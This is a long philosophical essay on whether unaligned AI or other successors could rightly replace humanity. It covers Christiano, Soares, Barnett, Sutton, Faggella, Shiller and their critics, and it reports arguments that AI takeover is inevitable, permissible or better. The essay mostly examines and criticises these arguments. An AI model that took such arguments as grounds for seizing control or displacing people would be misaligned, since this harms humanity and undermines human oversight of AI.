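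Some people might also doubt that a civilisation happy to run this test is itself nice. To see how aliens behave when they think nobody is watching, their makers would have to give them false fossils and a false sky. They would also have to let animals in the simulation evolve, with all the pain that involves, and then decide what to do with the nine civilisations out of ten that failed.

### Could anyone predict what the aliens would do?

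One commenter thought that predicting an alien civilisation might be about as hard as aligning an AI. The aliens would have to be selective as well as generous, because if they would hand control to anybody, giving it to them is no better than giving it to a random civilisation. So they have to test their own simulated aliens, who have to test theirs, and so on. People would need to predict the results of this long chain of tests.

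A perfectly simulated civilisation uses less computing power than the one simulating it, and any civilisation it simulates must use less again. People who relied on perfect simulations could therefore pass control only to civilisations smaller than their own. Without perfect simulations, they would have to predict what the aliens would do in a situation that was never simulated, and the commenter doubted that we know enough about alien societies to do this.

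Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution would have enough computing power to run many other simulations. They could put individual aliens and groups in many situations and see what they decided. When a decision depended on a huge calculation, they could show the aliens a made-up result, because simulating someone who thinks she has seen the answer takes little more computation than simulating her brain. They could also recruit some aliens to explain the others.

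This is quite a good answer to the narrow question of whether the aliens would pass on control. It also suggests that Hanson and Sullivan were right in 1998 to reject strong unknowability for minds like these, since people who had watched a species for its entire history, with native guides, would know a great deal about what it wanted. But the guides might be unreliable once they understood what their visitors were deciding.

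But the test measures one kind of generosity at one moment. Aristotle might have been willing to give the world to strangers rather than let it die, yet he defended slavery. And if values change with wealth and power, as Hanson argues, a species that acquires a galaxy may not keep the values it had when it held only a simulated planet. Anyone who wanted to know the motives of far-future successors would have to simulate the far future too.

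### Keeping the option open

Christiano did not recommend the plan. He thought people should strongly prefer an aligned AI, even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned AI would give them more time to think before doing anything irreversible. He did not expect anyone to have a satisfactory account of what makes life worth living by the time someone builds advanced AI, and there will be only one chance to build it.

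As with Roden's irreversible experiment, information is worth most before the decision, and this holds even for a successor that would on average do better than humans. Suppose that a successor has a 90% chance of being worth 1.2, which is better than humans would manage by themselves, and a 10% chance of being worth nothing. Handing over now is worth 1.08, which beats keeping control at 1. But if people keep control, study the successor and hand over only if it is good, they can expect

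0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.18.

This supports premise 2, but only if strong unknowability is false and people can learn something by waiting.

The calculation assumes that the people in control will use the time to think. One commenter feared that the first powerful AIs would belong to groups with bad aims, such as a company trying to get richer or an army trying to win. An AI aligned with a dictator keeps the dictator's options open, and he may not want to reconsider anything, so whether an aligned AI keeps humanity's options open depends on who operates it.

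The argument is a reason for someone trustworthy to remain able to decide later, but it doesn't favour preserving oneself in particular. A single person who lived for a million years could fill this role only if she stayed willing to change her mind and remained someone whose decision others could accept.

### Soares's seven outcomes

Nate Soares also wants people to build aligned AI, but he thinks much less of the alternatives than Christiano does. In a 2022 essay, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, he compared four ways the future might go. Humans might align a superintelligence with what they would ideally want, or somehow never build one. A random alien species might take over with a superintelligence that served the aliens' goals. Or humans might build a misaligned superintelligence.

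Soares expected aligned superintelligence to do drastically better than humans alone, and aliens to do drastically better than misaligned AI. He was less sure that humans alone would do better than aliens.

Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger, who expanded the essay from a shorter draft, asked him to sort the possible results into seven groups. The table gives Soares's odds for one case, in which humans never build superintelligence and nobody conquers them. The percentages are calculated from the odds.

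| Outcome | What it means | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 10 | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the space we can reach with glorious human civilisations, where people realise their potential and far fewer bad things happen for no reason | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 2 | 3% |
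| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1 | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 | under 0.5% |

Soares says his figures are rough, unstable and off the cuff, and do not come from a model. Still, he is optimistic about ordinary humans, giving them an 82% chance of at least a Weak Utopia if nobody interferes.

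But he expects somebody to interfere. He gives humans without superintelligence a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of the universe, a 50% chance of losing it to evolved aliens, and a 30% chance of losing it to a misaligned AI built by aliens. The chance that humans both keep control and reach at least a Weak Utopia is then about 0.2 × 82%, or 16%. If he is even roughly right, people who refuse every artificial successor to keep humans in charge would probably be leaving the future to aliens or an alien-built AI without meaning to.

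The prediction that aliens will arrive rests on an argument that Soares largely credits to Hanson. If intelligent life evolves easily, ambitious species will spread and take up the available space, so new species can evolve only in places the others have not yet reached. Humans seem to have appeared fairly early in the universe's history, which is some evidence that the universe is like this. Since the aliens have not reached us yet, Soares expects the nearest to be more than 100 million light-years away.

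Even if aliens would make good successors, at that distance they would arrive late. Soares thinks the fate of all the stars within roughly 250 million light-years of Earth may depend on what humans build.

### Why evolved aliens might be better heirs

Soares expects aliens to be very strange, but he thinks minds shaped by something like natural selection will have more in common with one another than with an AI built by anything like the methods of 2022. He finds it quite plausible that aliens will share a lot of our values, but not that misaligned AI will.

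Soares suggests that humans came to care about strangers because they depended on people outside their families, were not clever enough to work out exactly when each kindness would benefit them, and developed too quickly for natural selection to limit their generosity to what was strictly useful. Other species may have been through something similar, though he does not know how common this is. He tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us only grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller number would be friendly.

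He also thinks that aliens might have no experience at all. He puts the chance that many advanced species are sentient at between 25% and 33%, and the chance that his thinking contains a huge mistake at about one in four. To make the idea seem less absurd, he describes a time machine that performs a random series of actions, then resets the universe unless it is full of paper clips. Eventually one series will work. Anyone living in that universe would see factories and defences that looked like part of a brilliant plan, even though nobody had planned them.

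The example shows that a process can in principle steer the world very effectively without consciousness, but not that an evolved species is likely to work this way. Nobody can build such a machine, and the only powerful planners that we know of are conscious. Soares does not give his full reasons, which depend on his own unfinished theory of consciousness.

Soares thinks the range of outcomes is wider if aliens are conscious. Creatures with feelings are more likely to want things that involve feelings, which could be wonderful or horrible. A machine that makes paper clips has no reason to be cruel for the sake of cruelty, but a species that understands pain could come to enjoy causing it. Soares expects this to be rare, and thinks a random alien future would on average be a lot better than an empty universe.

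He would be happy to have some very unpleasant aliens as neighbours. He imagines intelligent ants who would murder us and lay eggs in our bodies if they could, and who keep the peace only because we are well defended. He thinks humans would still find them charming and make cartoons about them.

Such ants are much easier to like when one can defend oneself against them. Soares expects civilisations that meet in space to be equally advanced, so neither could easily destroy the other, and both would do better by trading. An heir has no equally powerful neighbour to restrain it. The ants could therefore be quite good trading partners but terrible successors, and premise 2 depends on this difference.

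Soares guesses that a future left to aliens would be worth something, but orders of magnitude less than one left to humans who never became any cleverer. If an alien future is worth no more than 0.01 in Christiano's calculation, the bar for a good successor rises from 0.9 to at most 0.901. So on Soares's view, the hope that aliens will use the space if we die out should hardly affect anyone's decision.

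Christiano has a weak intuition that goodness doesn't depend on incredibly detailed facts about a civilisation, so aliens from a planet 10% smaller than ours would be worth about as much as we are. Soares thinks a lot depends on accidents of history. He even warns against trying to get a better AI by using a process more like evolution, which is what Christiano's example involves. We have only one example of an intelligent species, and both men say they are very uncertain.

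### Whose standard?

One reader of Soares's essay was confused about what "value" meant. Soares relies on Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which depends on whose wishes one extrapolates. Someone replied that readers should use their own idea of good. If they do, it is not very surprising that humans rank above aliens, who would presumably rank their own future first.

The ranking is still useful, because people have to choose by some standard and can only use one they hold. Like Yudkowsky, Soares hopes for a future full of strange new minds and regards that hope as part of human values, so he doesn't rank anything lower just for not being human.

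A few people would set the standard much lower. One commenter on Christiano's essay wrote that paper clips were "not really that bad", because humanity would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe. He did not believe his descendants in a million years would share his values either, and thought their aims might seem just as ridiculous to him.

Someone replied, much as Grace answered Hanson, that people's basic wants have stayed the same since they lived in caves. Our descendants may pursue love and beauty in ways we can't recognise, but a machine that makes paper clips doesn't pursue them at all. The first commenter answered that an upload differs from us far more than we differ from a caveman, so even the basic wants may not survive. If he is right, human descendants could be as bad as paper clips, but as in Carlsmith's reply to Hanson, that wouldn't make paper clips any better.

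### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

Soares's ranking assumes that an unaligned AI would be stranger than an alien. The researcher Matthew Barnett disputes a similar assumption in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He says developers will probably train AIs largely on human data, which is full of human ideas about what is worth having. He expects an unaligned AI's preferences to be similar, though not identical, to the ones it learned from. Aliens will not have learned from human writing.

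Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, just as a con man can understand honesty without being honest. But Barnett sees little reason to assume that the AIs people actually build will want anything as random as paper clips.

Barnett's main argument is about total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total welfare, no matter whose it is. Some utilitarians measure welfare by pleasant experience and others by satisfied preferences. In both versions, it doesn't matter in itself whether the preferences are human. If AIs will get what they want whether or not humans want the same thing, Barnett sees no obvious utilitarian reason to prefer aligned AIs.

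Barnett doubts one possible reply, that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may well arise in many kinds of complex mind. Even an AI that made paper clips might enjoy making them. He doesn't think a person's wish for a luxury watch is much nobler than an AI's wish for a paper clip, and satisfying either could make someone happy.

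Another reply is that AIs with human preferences would be more likely to fill the universe with happy beings on purpose. Barnett thinks this is more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians, and humans usually breed other conscious creatures for food. Many people also want to leave nature as it is, which would stop an aligned AI from covering it with computers full of happy minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. How many conscious AIs they create would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers are cheaper than unconscious ones, as it would in an unaligned civilisation.

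Barnett concludes that alignment could be good or bad by total utilitarian standards, and is plausibly about neutral. He quotes the PepsiCo passage and says he is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs than Christiano is. For a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences, Christiano's two properties are much harder to separate, because if an AI is a moral patient, it is good in itself for the AI to get what it wants. It could still be bad overall if the AI wants to hurt others.

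### By-products and deliberate efforts

A reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that most future beings will not come from economic production. The commenter doubts that rich people in the far future will compete for status by owning enormous amounts of computation unless they have thought hard about what they want, and thinking hard should also make them more altruistic. The commenter admits that none of these considerations makes a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

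Christiano had made a related point in 2018, in the comments on his own essay. He wrote that if we do not value an AI's goals for their own sake, we should not expect to get much value from them by luck, because nobody will be trying to produce it. A clothes factory also produces some heat, but someone who wants heat would do far better to buy a heater.

A small sum shows what this disagreement turns on. Suppose that a civilisation spends a fraction *a* of its resources on creating good lives deliberately. The rest goes on other things, which produce good lives as a by-product with efficiency *e*, where deliberate effort has an efficiency of 1. The total is

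*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*.

Suppose that humans with aligned AI spend 5% of their resources this way, unaligned AIs spend none of theirs this way, and *e* is 1%. The human future is then worth 0.0595 and the AI future 0.01, so the human future is about six times as valuable even though humans spend 95% of their resources selfishly. If *e* is 50%, the figures are 0.525 and 0.5, so the two futures are almost equally valuable.

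Barnett could also reply that unaligned AIs trained on human writing might be as altruistic as we are, or more so. If they also spent 5%, the two futures would be equal whatever the value of *e*. His argument therefore needs either efficient by-products or altruistic AIs, and he cannot rely on the second without knowing something about what the AIs will want.

### The people who are already alive

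Barnett is not a strict utilitarian, and he gives other reasons to want aligned AI. Nearly everyone wants to avoid death, so AIs that share human preferences would probably try to keep people alive. He thinks this is a better reason to work on alignment than the hope of a happier universe.

The same concern for living people makes him reluctant to slow AI down, because he expects advanced AI to benefit them greatly, and billions will die of old age without radical life extension. He considers a policy that delays a cure for ageing by 100 years and reduces the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Someone who cares most about preserving the human species could accept this. But with eight billion people alive, a one-point reduction would save 80 million of them on average, while almost all of the eight billion would die before the cure arrived.

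Christiano advises taking more time before doing anything irreversible. This is good advice for a species, which can wait a century, but a person who hopes to see the far future herself probably can't wait that long unless someone cures ageing first. Barnett expects the cure to come sooner if people don't delay the machines she is afraid to trust.

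## The current dispute over AI replacing humanity

Matthew Barnett wants advanced AI soon, partly because it might save people alive today from dying of old age. Some people who work on AI would welcome a future that belonged to machines even if no humans were alive to see it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain just a tool. The organiser, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

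The guests wanted different outcomes. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be all right if no humans survived. Others hoped to upgrade humanity and preserve some version of it.

It is unclear how common such views are. Vox calls them highly influential, but a meeting about worthy successors will attract people who like the idea. Vox's reporter guesses that the average person would find them repugnant. The writer who imagined llamas peacefully replacing chimpanzees thought that a large fraction of people in AI safety would endorse replacement by a good enough AI, but a reader disagreed. None of these impressions comes from a poll.

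In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports that the author David A. Price calls such people the "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline describes them as hoping for the end of humanity, but the article describes some of them as "pretty okay" with it. Successionists often add that replacement will happen anyway. These positions involve three separate claims, that replacement is inevitable, that it is permissible, and that it would be better than the alternative. A person can accept the first two and reject the third. For example, a woman might believe that her village will empty as the young leave for the city, and that they do nothing wrong by leaving, but still think it a great pity.

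### Will it happen anyway?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument for inevitability in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
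3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable.

The first step shows that stopping everyone from building a successor would be hard, but not that it would be impossible. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, yet as far as anyone knows, no one has cloned a person, even though no world government exists to prevent it. Restraint would probably be harder with AI, because a cloned baby does little for whoever makes it, whereas a more capable machine could make its owners rich.

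The fourth step fits the history of humans and chimpanzees better than it fits human politics, where highly intelligent people, such as physics professors, seldom run countries. A large enough gap in intelligence may matter more than the small gaps between people. But a machine also needs a goal that power would help it achieve, and Gallow's work on instrumental convergence suggests that this is less certain than it seems.

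Sutton's conclusion also covers very different outcomes. Even if he is right, someone who wants to preserve herself might still inherit the future as an augmented human, since she could remain the same person. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this is unlikely. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), he points out that people have not merged with their swords, guns, cars or laptops. Surgeons could implant a gun in someone's arm, but it would be a terrible idea. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. Now the human adds nothing, and Alexander expects the same to be true of AI in general by the time people can really merge with it.

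People have merged with a few tools, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, but these mostly restore abilities that other people have. If Alexander is right, a person who augmented herself might live very well but have little or no influence over the future.

Even if some kind of succession is inevitable, people need not be glad about it. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) presented AI as a step the universe was bound to take and said people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage is a good attitude towards many inevitable things, including death, but inevitability is no reason for pride. And since Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, people still have a reason to influence which kind they get, as Patel concluded even though he accepted all four steps.

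Sutton has sometimes sounded less open to bad outcomes. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good", though he thought they would take several decades to create.

### Permission to stand aside

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession. In the Patel interview, he argues mostly from modesty. He asks how much control one species on one planet should have over the future, and warns against feeling entitled to it because we were here first. He thinks people should work on their own goals and families, which are much easier to control than the universe. He also thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad, which makes him more open to change.

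Patel answered that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have been fed up with the tsar and still wanted to know what kind of change she was agreeing to. The appeal to modesty has another problem, because building a successor to humanity would be one of the largest decisions anyone ever made about the future, and a few engineers would be making it for everyone. Someone who thinks it presumptuous to control the future has at least as much reason to object to the engineers as to the people who want to stop them.

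Sutton said later in the interview that change should be voluntary. The condition is attractive but hard to reconcile with the claim that AI succession is inevitable. A person can decline a brain implant even if her neighbour gets one, but if AIs take control of the planet, they will control her future whether or not she agreed to it.

He also said that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or see them as not us and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship would not be much reassurance, because the Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power. He compared making AI to raising children. Parents should not plan for a son to become president, but they can try to give him values that will make him behave decently if he does.

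Fairness to machines is another possible reason for letting them take over. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's warning against holding AI agents to an inferior status. If AIs came to have interests that mattered, his warning would be reasonable, but it would not justify replacing humanity, just as a family that adopts a child owes her a place in the home without anyone else having to leave.

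### Passing on the torch

Faggella argues that replacement could be better. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his interviews as exploring the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Christiano's good successor has to satisfy people by their own standards, but Faggella wants people to ask "cosmic questions" that do not tie morality to human chromosomes. Vox reports that at the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thought that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine, perhaps we should let it.

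One question is whether AI would be conscious, since a machine that felt nothing could spread through the galaxy without taking consciousness with it. If AI were conscious, the goal of spreading consciousness would be a reason to create it. But conscious machines could exist alongside humans, so that goal gives humans no reason to disappear unless the two compete for resources.

The AI company researcher at the symposium offered a different consolation, saying that developers had trained AIs on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Barnett also relies on this training when he argues that unaligned AIs may want roughly what we want. But in his 2026 talk, Sutton predicts that future AI will learn from its own experience instead of from human data, and will be much more powerful as a result. If Sutton is right, the successors that take over may owe much less to human writing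 than today's systems do, and the researcher's consolation may not apply to them.

Sutton's prediction also weakens the case for his own optimism. He told Patel that the universe is moving from an age of replication to an age of design. Parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects people to understand the minds they design. That understanding would be a good answer to premise 1, but the makers of a machine that learns from experience design how it learns, while what it ends up knowing depends on what happens to it, so after fifty years it might be about as hard to predict as a child.

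### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a much more careful argument that replacement would be better in a 2017 article. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, does not claim that it is inevitable or appeal to the point of view of the universe. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, friendship and creativity.
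2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and ageing.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans do.
5. So people should bring about the extinction of humanity and leave its resources to artificial beings.

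Shiller calls step 3 the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by comparing it with a principle most people already accept, that we should not make future generations much worse off for our own small benefit. Suppose a government keeps burning coal and leaves a hot, miserable world. Its policy will also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so most people alive in 2200 would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, but it still seems wrong.

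Shiller concludes that the policy is wrong because it chooses a worse future over a better one. But if people should avoid choosing worse futures, it is hard to see why they would have no reason to choose better ones. He adds that if only harms counted, nearly every important policy would be wrong, since nearly all do some harm in the far future.

Shiller suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the last, without anyone killing people or forbidding them to have children. The final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether this gradual replacement is an obligation or merely the "good and decent thing" to do. He also allows that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

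One of the three objections Shiller considers is that imperfection makes life better, because nobody can achieve anything without the possibility of failure. He replies that designers could give artificial beings as much imperfection as was good for them, including gambling problems and hopeless love lives, and that it would be very surprising if humans already had exactly the right amount. Another objection is that people could improve themselves instead. He thinks building new minds will be easier than repairing old ones, and adds that human bodies need a lot of food and land.

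The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that a token number of humans could survive in small communities.

This answer weakens his conclusion more than he acknowledges. Suppose that artificial beings get six times as much well-being out of each unit of resources as humans do. If humans keep a fraction *h* of the resources, the total is

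*h* + 6(1 − *h*).

With no humans, this comes to 6. If humans keep 1%, it is 5.95, a loss of less than 1%. So even someone who cares only about total well-being has very little reason to take the last step to extinction. On a single crowded planet, 1% might support only a small population. But if the machines can settle other stars, humans could keep the whole Earth and still use much less than 1% of the resources. Shiller gives a good argument for creating many artificial beings, but it provides little reason to end humanity once there is plenty of room.

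Shiller's argument also depends heavily on step 2. He mentions that minds cleverer than our own may be difficult to predict and control, and then assumes that designers will get the characters they want. Someone who accepts premise 1 of the case for preserving oneself can therefore reject his argument at the start. But the assumption makes his article a useful test, because anyone who would still refuse replacement must have an objection that does not depend on what successors would want.

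### What the last humans would lose

Step 3 applies only if present people would lose comparatively little by being replaced. Samuel Scheffler's lectures on the afterlife give a reason to doubt this. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but humanity dies out with the people now alive. He thinks many of them would lose interest in much of what they do. For example, there would be less point in looking for a cure for cancer that would take eighty years to find.

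Shiller's last generation would have successors, and it may matter a good deal who they were. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, draws on the same idea of a collective afterlife to argue that making such offspring could give our lives more meaning. The cancer researcher might not feel that her work was pointless if the machines would benefit from it, or at least continue the science she loved. But machines do not get cancer, and many other human projects are also for people with human bodies. The value of those projects would not survive as easily as the value of a mathematical proof.

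Other philosophers would accept artificial successors only in an emergency. Lavazza and Vilaça argue in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it from extinction. Their reply to Glannon, *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), considers an Earth that has become uninhabitable for all carbon-based life, in which case people might create silicon successors with human-like cognition. Another critic, Erler, said it would be more helpful to try to avoid extinction. *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) replies that this is compatible with Lavazza and Vilaça's approach.

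On this view, being better than us would not give a successor any claim to replace us. The llama essay also makes an exception: if extinction were nearly certain, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. Similarly, a man with no living relatives may leave his house to a stranger without thinking that the stranger deserves it more than relatives would have.

### Preferring one's own family

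The llama essay mainly argues that preferring one's own species is like preferring one's own family. It opposes sterilising or killing one's relatives to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people, and holds that this preference doesn't need a theory of why relatives are more valuable.

This example makes the case look easier than it is. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to sterilise or kill strangers too, so our horror may have nothing to do with family. Shiller's proposal harms nobody in this way, so a better comparison is a couple who can have a child of their own or make an artificial one who would probably be happier. Many couples would want their own child, and few people would blame them. This suggests that partiality can be reasonable even when the alternative is better from an impartial point of view.

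Family loyalty has limits, however. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons and not for another child's, but he may not keep the other child out of school to help his daughter. Similarly, a preference for humans might justify not creating successors without justifying cruelty to machines that already exist. One reader of the essay argued that not creating successors wrongs nobody, because beings who never exist have no wish to exist. Another replied that future humans do not exist yet either, and most people think we have responsibilities to them.

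The analogy is also weaker over long periods. On average, a person gets half her genes from each parent, so the share that comes from one particular ancestor *n* generations back is about

(½)ⁿ.

The share of a person's genes that a descendant inherits halves, on average, with each generation. After ten generations, or roughly 250 years, it is less than a thousandth. Nobody knows their descendants in the year 12,000 or has a special relationship with them. So people who want the far future to be human are moved mostly by loyalty to their species, and they have to defend their view on that basis.

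Readers also questioned the essay's appeal to biology. The essay calls the preference for one's own kind hardwired, but one reader replied that he also has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to ignore. He thought people might one day meet artificial beings who deserved their love more than humans do.

A preference for one's species is at least easier for others to share than a preference for oneself. If a woman wants humanity to inherit the future, nearly everyone she talks to already agrees with her.

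### Which side are you on?

The charge that this loyalty is an arbitrary prejudice goes back well before AI. The word "speciesism" comes from the debate about animals, where Peter Singer made it famous by comparing the neglect of animals' interests to racism and sexism. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Hanson similarly accuses people of fearing AI out of partiality to their own side.

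Bernard Williams replied to the charge in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He argued that racists do not usually treat "he is white" as a sufficient reason for anything, but rely on false claims that other races are stupid or dangerous. People do treat "she is a human being" as a reason to help someone, and they can do so without believing that humans are superior. Williams also held that nothing, including humanity, has cosmic importance, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. He thought we care specially about humans because we are human.

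He then imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who study humanity and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Someone might agree with them and want to help. Williams thought the only question left to ask such a person was which side he was on. (Yudkowsky's answer in 1998 would have been "with Them".)

Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make anyone with doubts feel like a traitor. Asking it does seem a poor way to settle whether a side is right. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that sharing a species is merely a biological relation, and so more like sharing a race than belonging to a family.

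Williams's argument works against Sutton's suggestion that people step aside from being human and take the universe's point of view, and against Faggella's cosmic questions. It is weaker against Shiller, who appeals to what humans already care about. A human may care about the happiness of future beings, whatever they are made of, and conclude from her own point of view that making room for machines would be better. Williams could reply that she also cares about humans in particular, but he cannot tell her how much this should count.

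### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason for refusing that does not depend on taking sides. In "Rescuing Conservatism", which is about conservatism in the non-political sense, he argued that people have a reason to keep valuable things that exist, and not just to keep up the total amount of value. Someone who destroyed a good painting to make room for a slightly better one would be treating the first painting as only a container for its value. Cohen's examples included his Oxford college, All Souls, and an old eraser he was simply attached to.

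Cohen's conservatism lets someone admit that machines would be better than us and still want to keep humanity. It also avoids the charge of speciesism, because a visiting alien could appreciate the human species and have the same reason to preserve it. But Cohen did not think that existing things should always be preserved. A good enough replacement could outweigh the reason to keep humanity, and Shiller thinks the replacement would be very good.

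If attachment to what exists is a reason to preserve it, the same reason applies to whatever replaces it. Loggers cut almost all the ancient forest in the eastern United States, and people now love the younger woods that grew back. If machines replaced humanity, someone in the year 3000 who accepted Cohen's argument would have a reason to preserve the machines.

A simple version of this conservatism would even favour sudden change over gradual change. Suppose a woman will give up an existing thing only for something at least 50% better. She will refuse ten successive replacements that are each 10% better than the last. But she would accept the final one if it were offered in one step, because it is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as good as what she has now.

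Cohen could answer that a thing often survives small changes without being replaced. All Souls College has had a complete turnover of fellows many times since the fifteenth century and is still the same college. Cohen's view therefore favours gradual change in humanity only if humanity can survive change as a college does.

### When does change become replacement?

The llama essay objects to replacement but not to very gradual change that each generation endorses. It considers a case in which a family's minds run on a computer, evolve very quickly and come out to repopulate the world. The author thinks this might be fine if the simulation had no errors and every intermediate person lived a full life in it. On this view, the chain of lives matters much more than how many calendar years the change takes.

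Shiller's version of extinction can be equally gradual. If each human generation is half the size of the last, eight billion people become fewer than one after 33 generations, since

8,000,000,000 / 2³³ ≈ 0.93.

If every couple had one child or none, humans would die out in about a thousand years, assuming thirty years per generation. Couples might be content with this, and with an artificial friend for the child they had. No generation would have to do anything dramatic. Alexander mentions a version in which humans die out because sexbots are more fun than real relationships.

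This future arrives gradually and with people's agreement, so someone who objects to it needs another reason. She could object that the artificial beings are not descended from humans, but Hanson would still call them our descendants. Whether the change counts as replacement therefore depends on which connection between generations matters, and gradual change makes it harder to notice when that connection has been lost.

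Endorsement is not a very reliable guide either. One reader of the essay wrote that in 2010 he would have been horrified by the person he had become by 2025. He resisted the changes for months but now fully endorses them, and he expects more like them. Requiring each generation to approve of the next in advance might prevent some improvements that people would later be glad of. If later approval is enough, almost any change will pass, as Carlsmith pointed out about successors who want suffering.

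### What a successor would need

Alexander is less attached to the human species than Williams was. He can imagine clever robots and cyborgs who settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, quarrel about politics and make art we could not understand. He can also imagine a machine that turns everything into paper clips, including the records of human history. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between these, and asks which human traits would make a successor acceptable.

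The first is consciousness, and he thinks its disappearance might be a total loss. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently capable mind, successors will have it. But it might come with only a few ways of processing information, and he notes that in humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, which AIs lacked when he wrote in 2024. This is only a weak reason to doubt that AI successors would be conscious, because nobody has shown that brain waves produce consciousness rather than merely accompany it in brains like ours.

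Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a language model might form something like a nation, or they might be closer to a hive mind. He does not say why a hive mind would be worse. One reason might be that a single mind has nobody to argue with it when it makes a mistake. Vinge, however, was quite hopeful about minds that merge and separate.

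Alexander adds art, science, philosophy and curiosity. A machine built to make paper clips would study physics because that would help it make them, but it would have no such reason to write music. He suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains work and that much other art comes from a wish to show off. Optimising an AI for a specific goal might eliminate both.

Even a successor with all these traits would leave him uneasy. He imagines a fleet of aliens, conscious and more advanced than we are, who plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He thinks even Larry Page would want people to defeat them with a computer virus if they could. He does not consider this speciesist, any more than it would be racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. In his view, the aliens have no right to our lives, liberty or property, and their willingness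 to take them suggests that they are not as superior as they think.

Self-defense is a good reason to resist violent successors, but it does not support loyalty to the species, since people may also defend themselves against human murderers. It gives no reason to object if humans choose to have fewer children and leave the world to machines that never threatened anyone. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it happened without force.

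Erik Hoel wants to keep the future human whether or not anyone uses force. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he treats this as a basic moral principle because our judgements become less certain the more a civilisation differs from the humans we know. He asks what the murder of one individual would mean to a planet-wide mind, or to a digital mind that could copy itself endlessly. Unlike the llama objection, this argument depends partly on premise 1. But if our standards do not apply to such a future, we cannot use them to call it bad. Hoel would do better to argue that we have no reason to give up a future we can value for one we cannot assess.

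A post on the Canadian Philosophical Association's website argues that people may favour strangers over their own descendants. It uses Parfit's idea that continuity matters more than identity. In its example, our descendants torture children as an art form and regard us as primitive. Their rivals are an unrelated species that supports what we care about most. The post argues that we should help the other species if we can.

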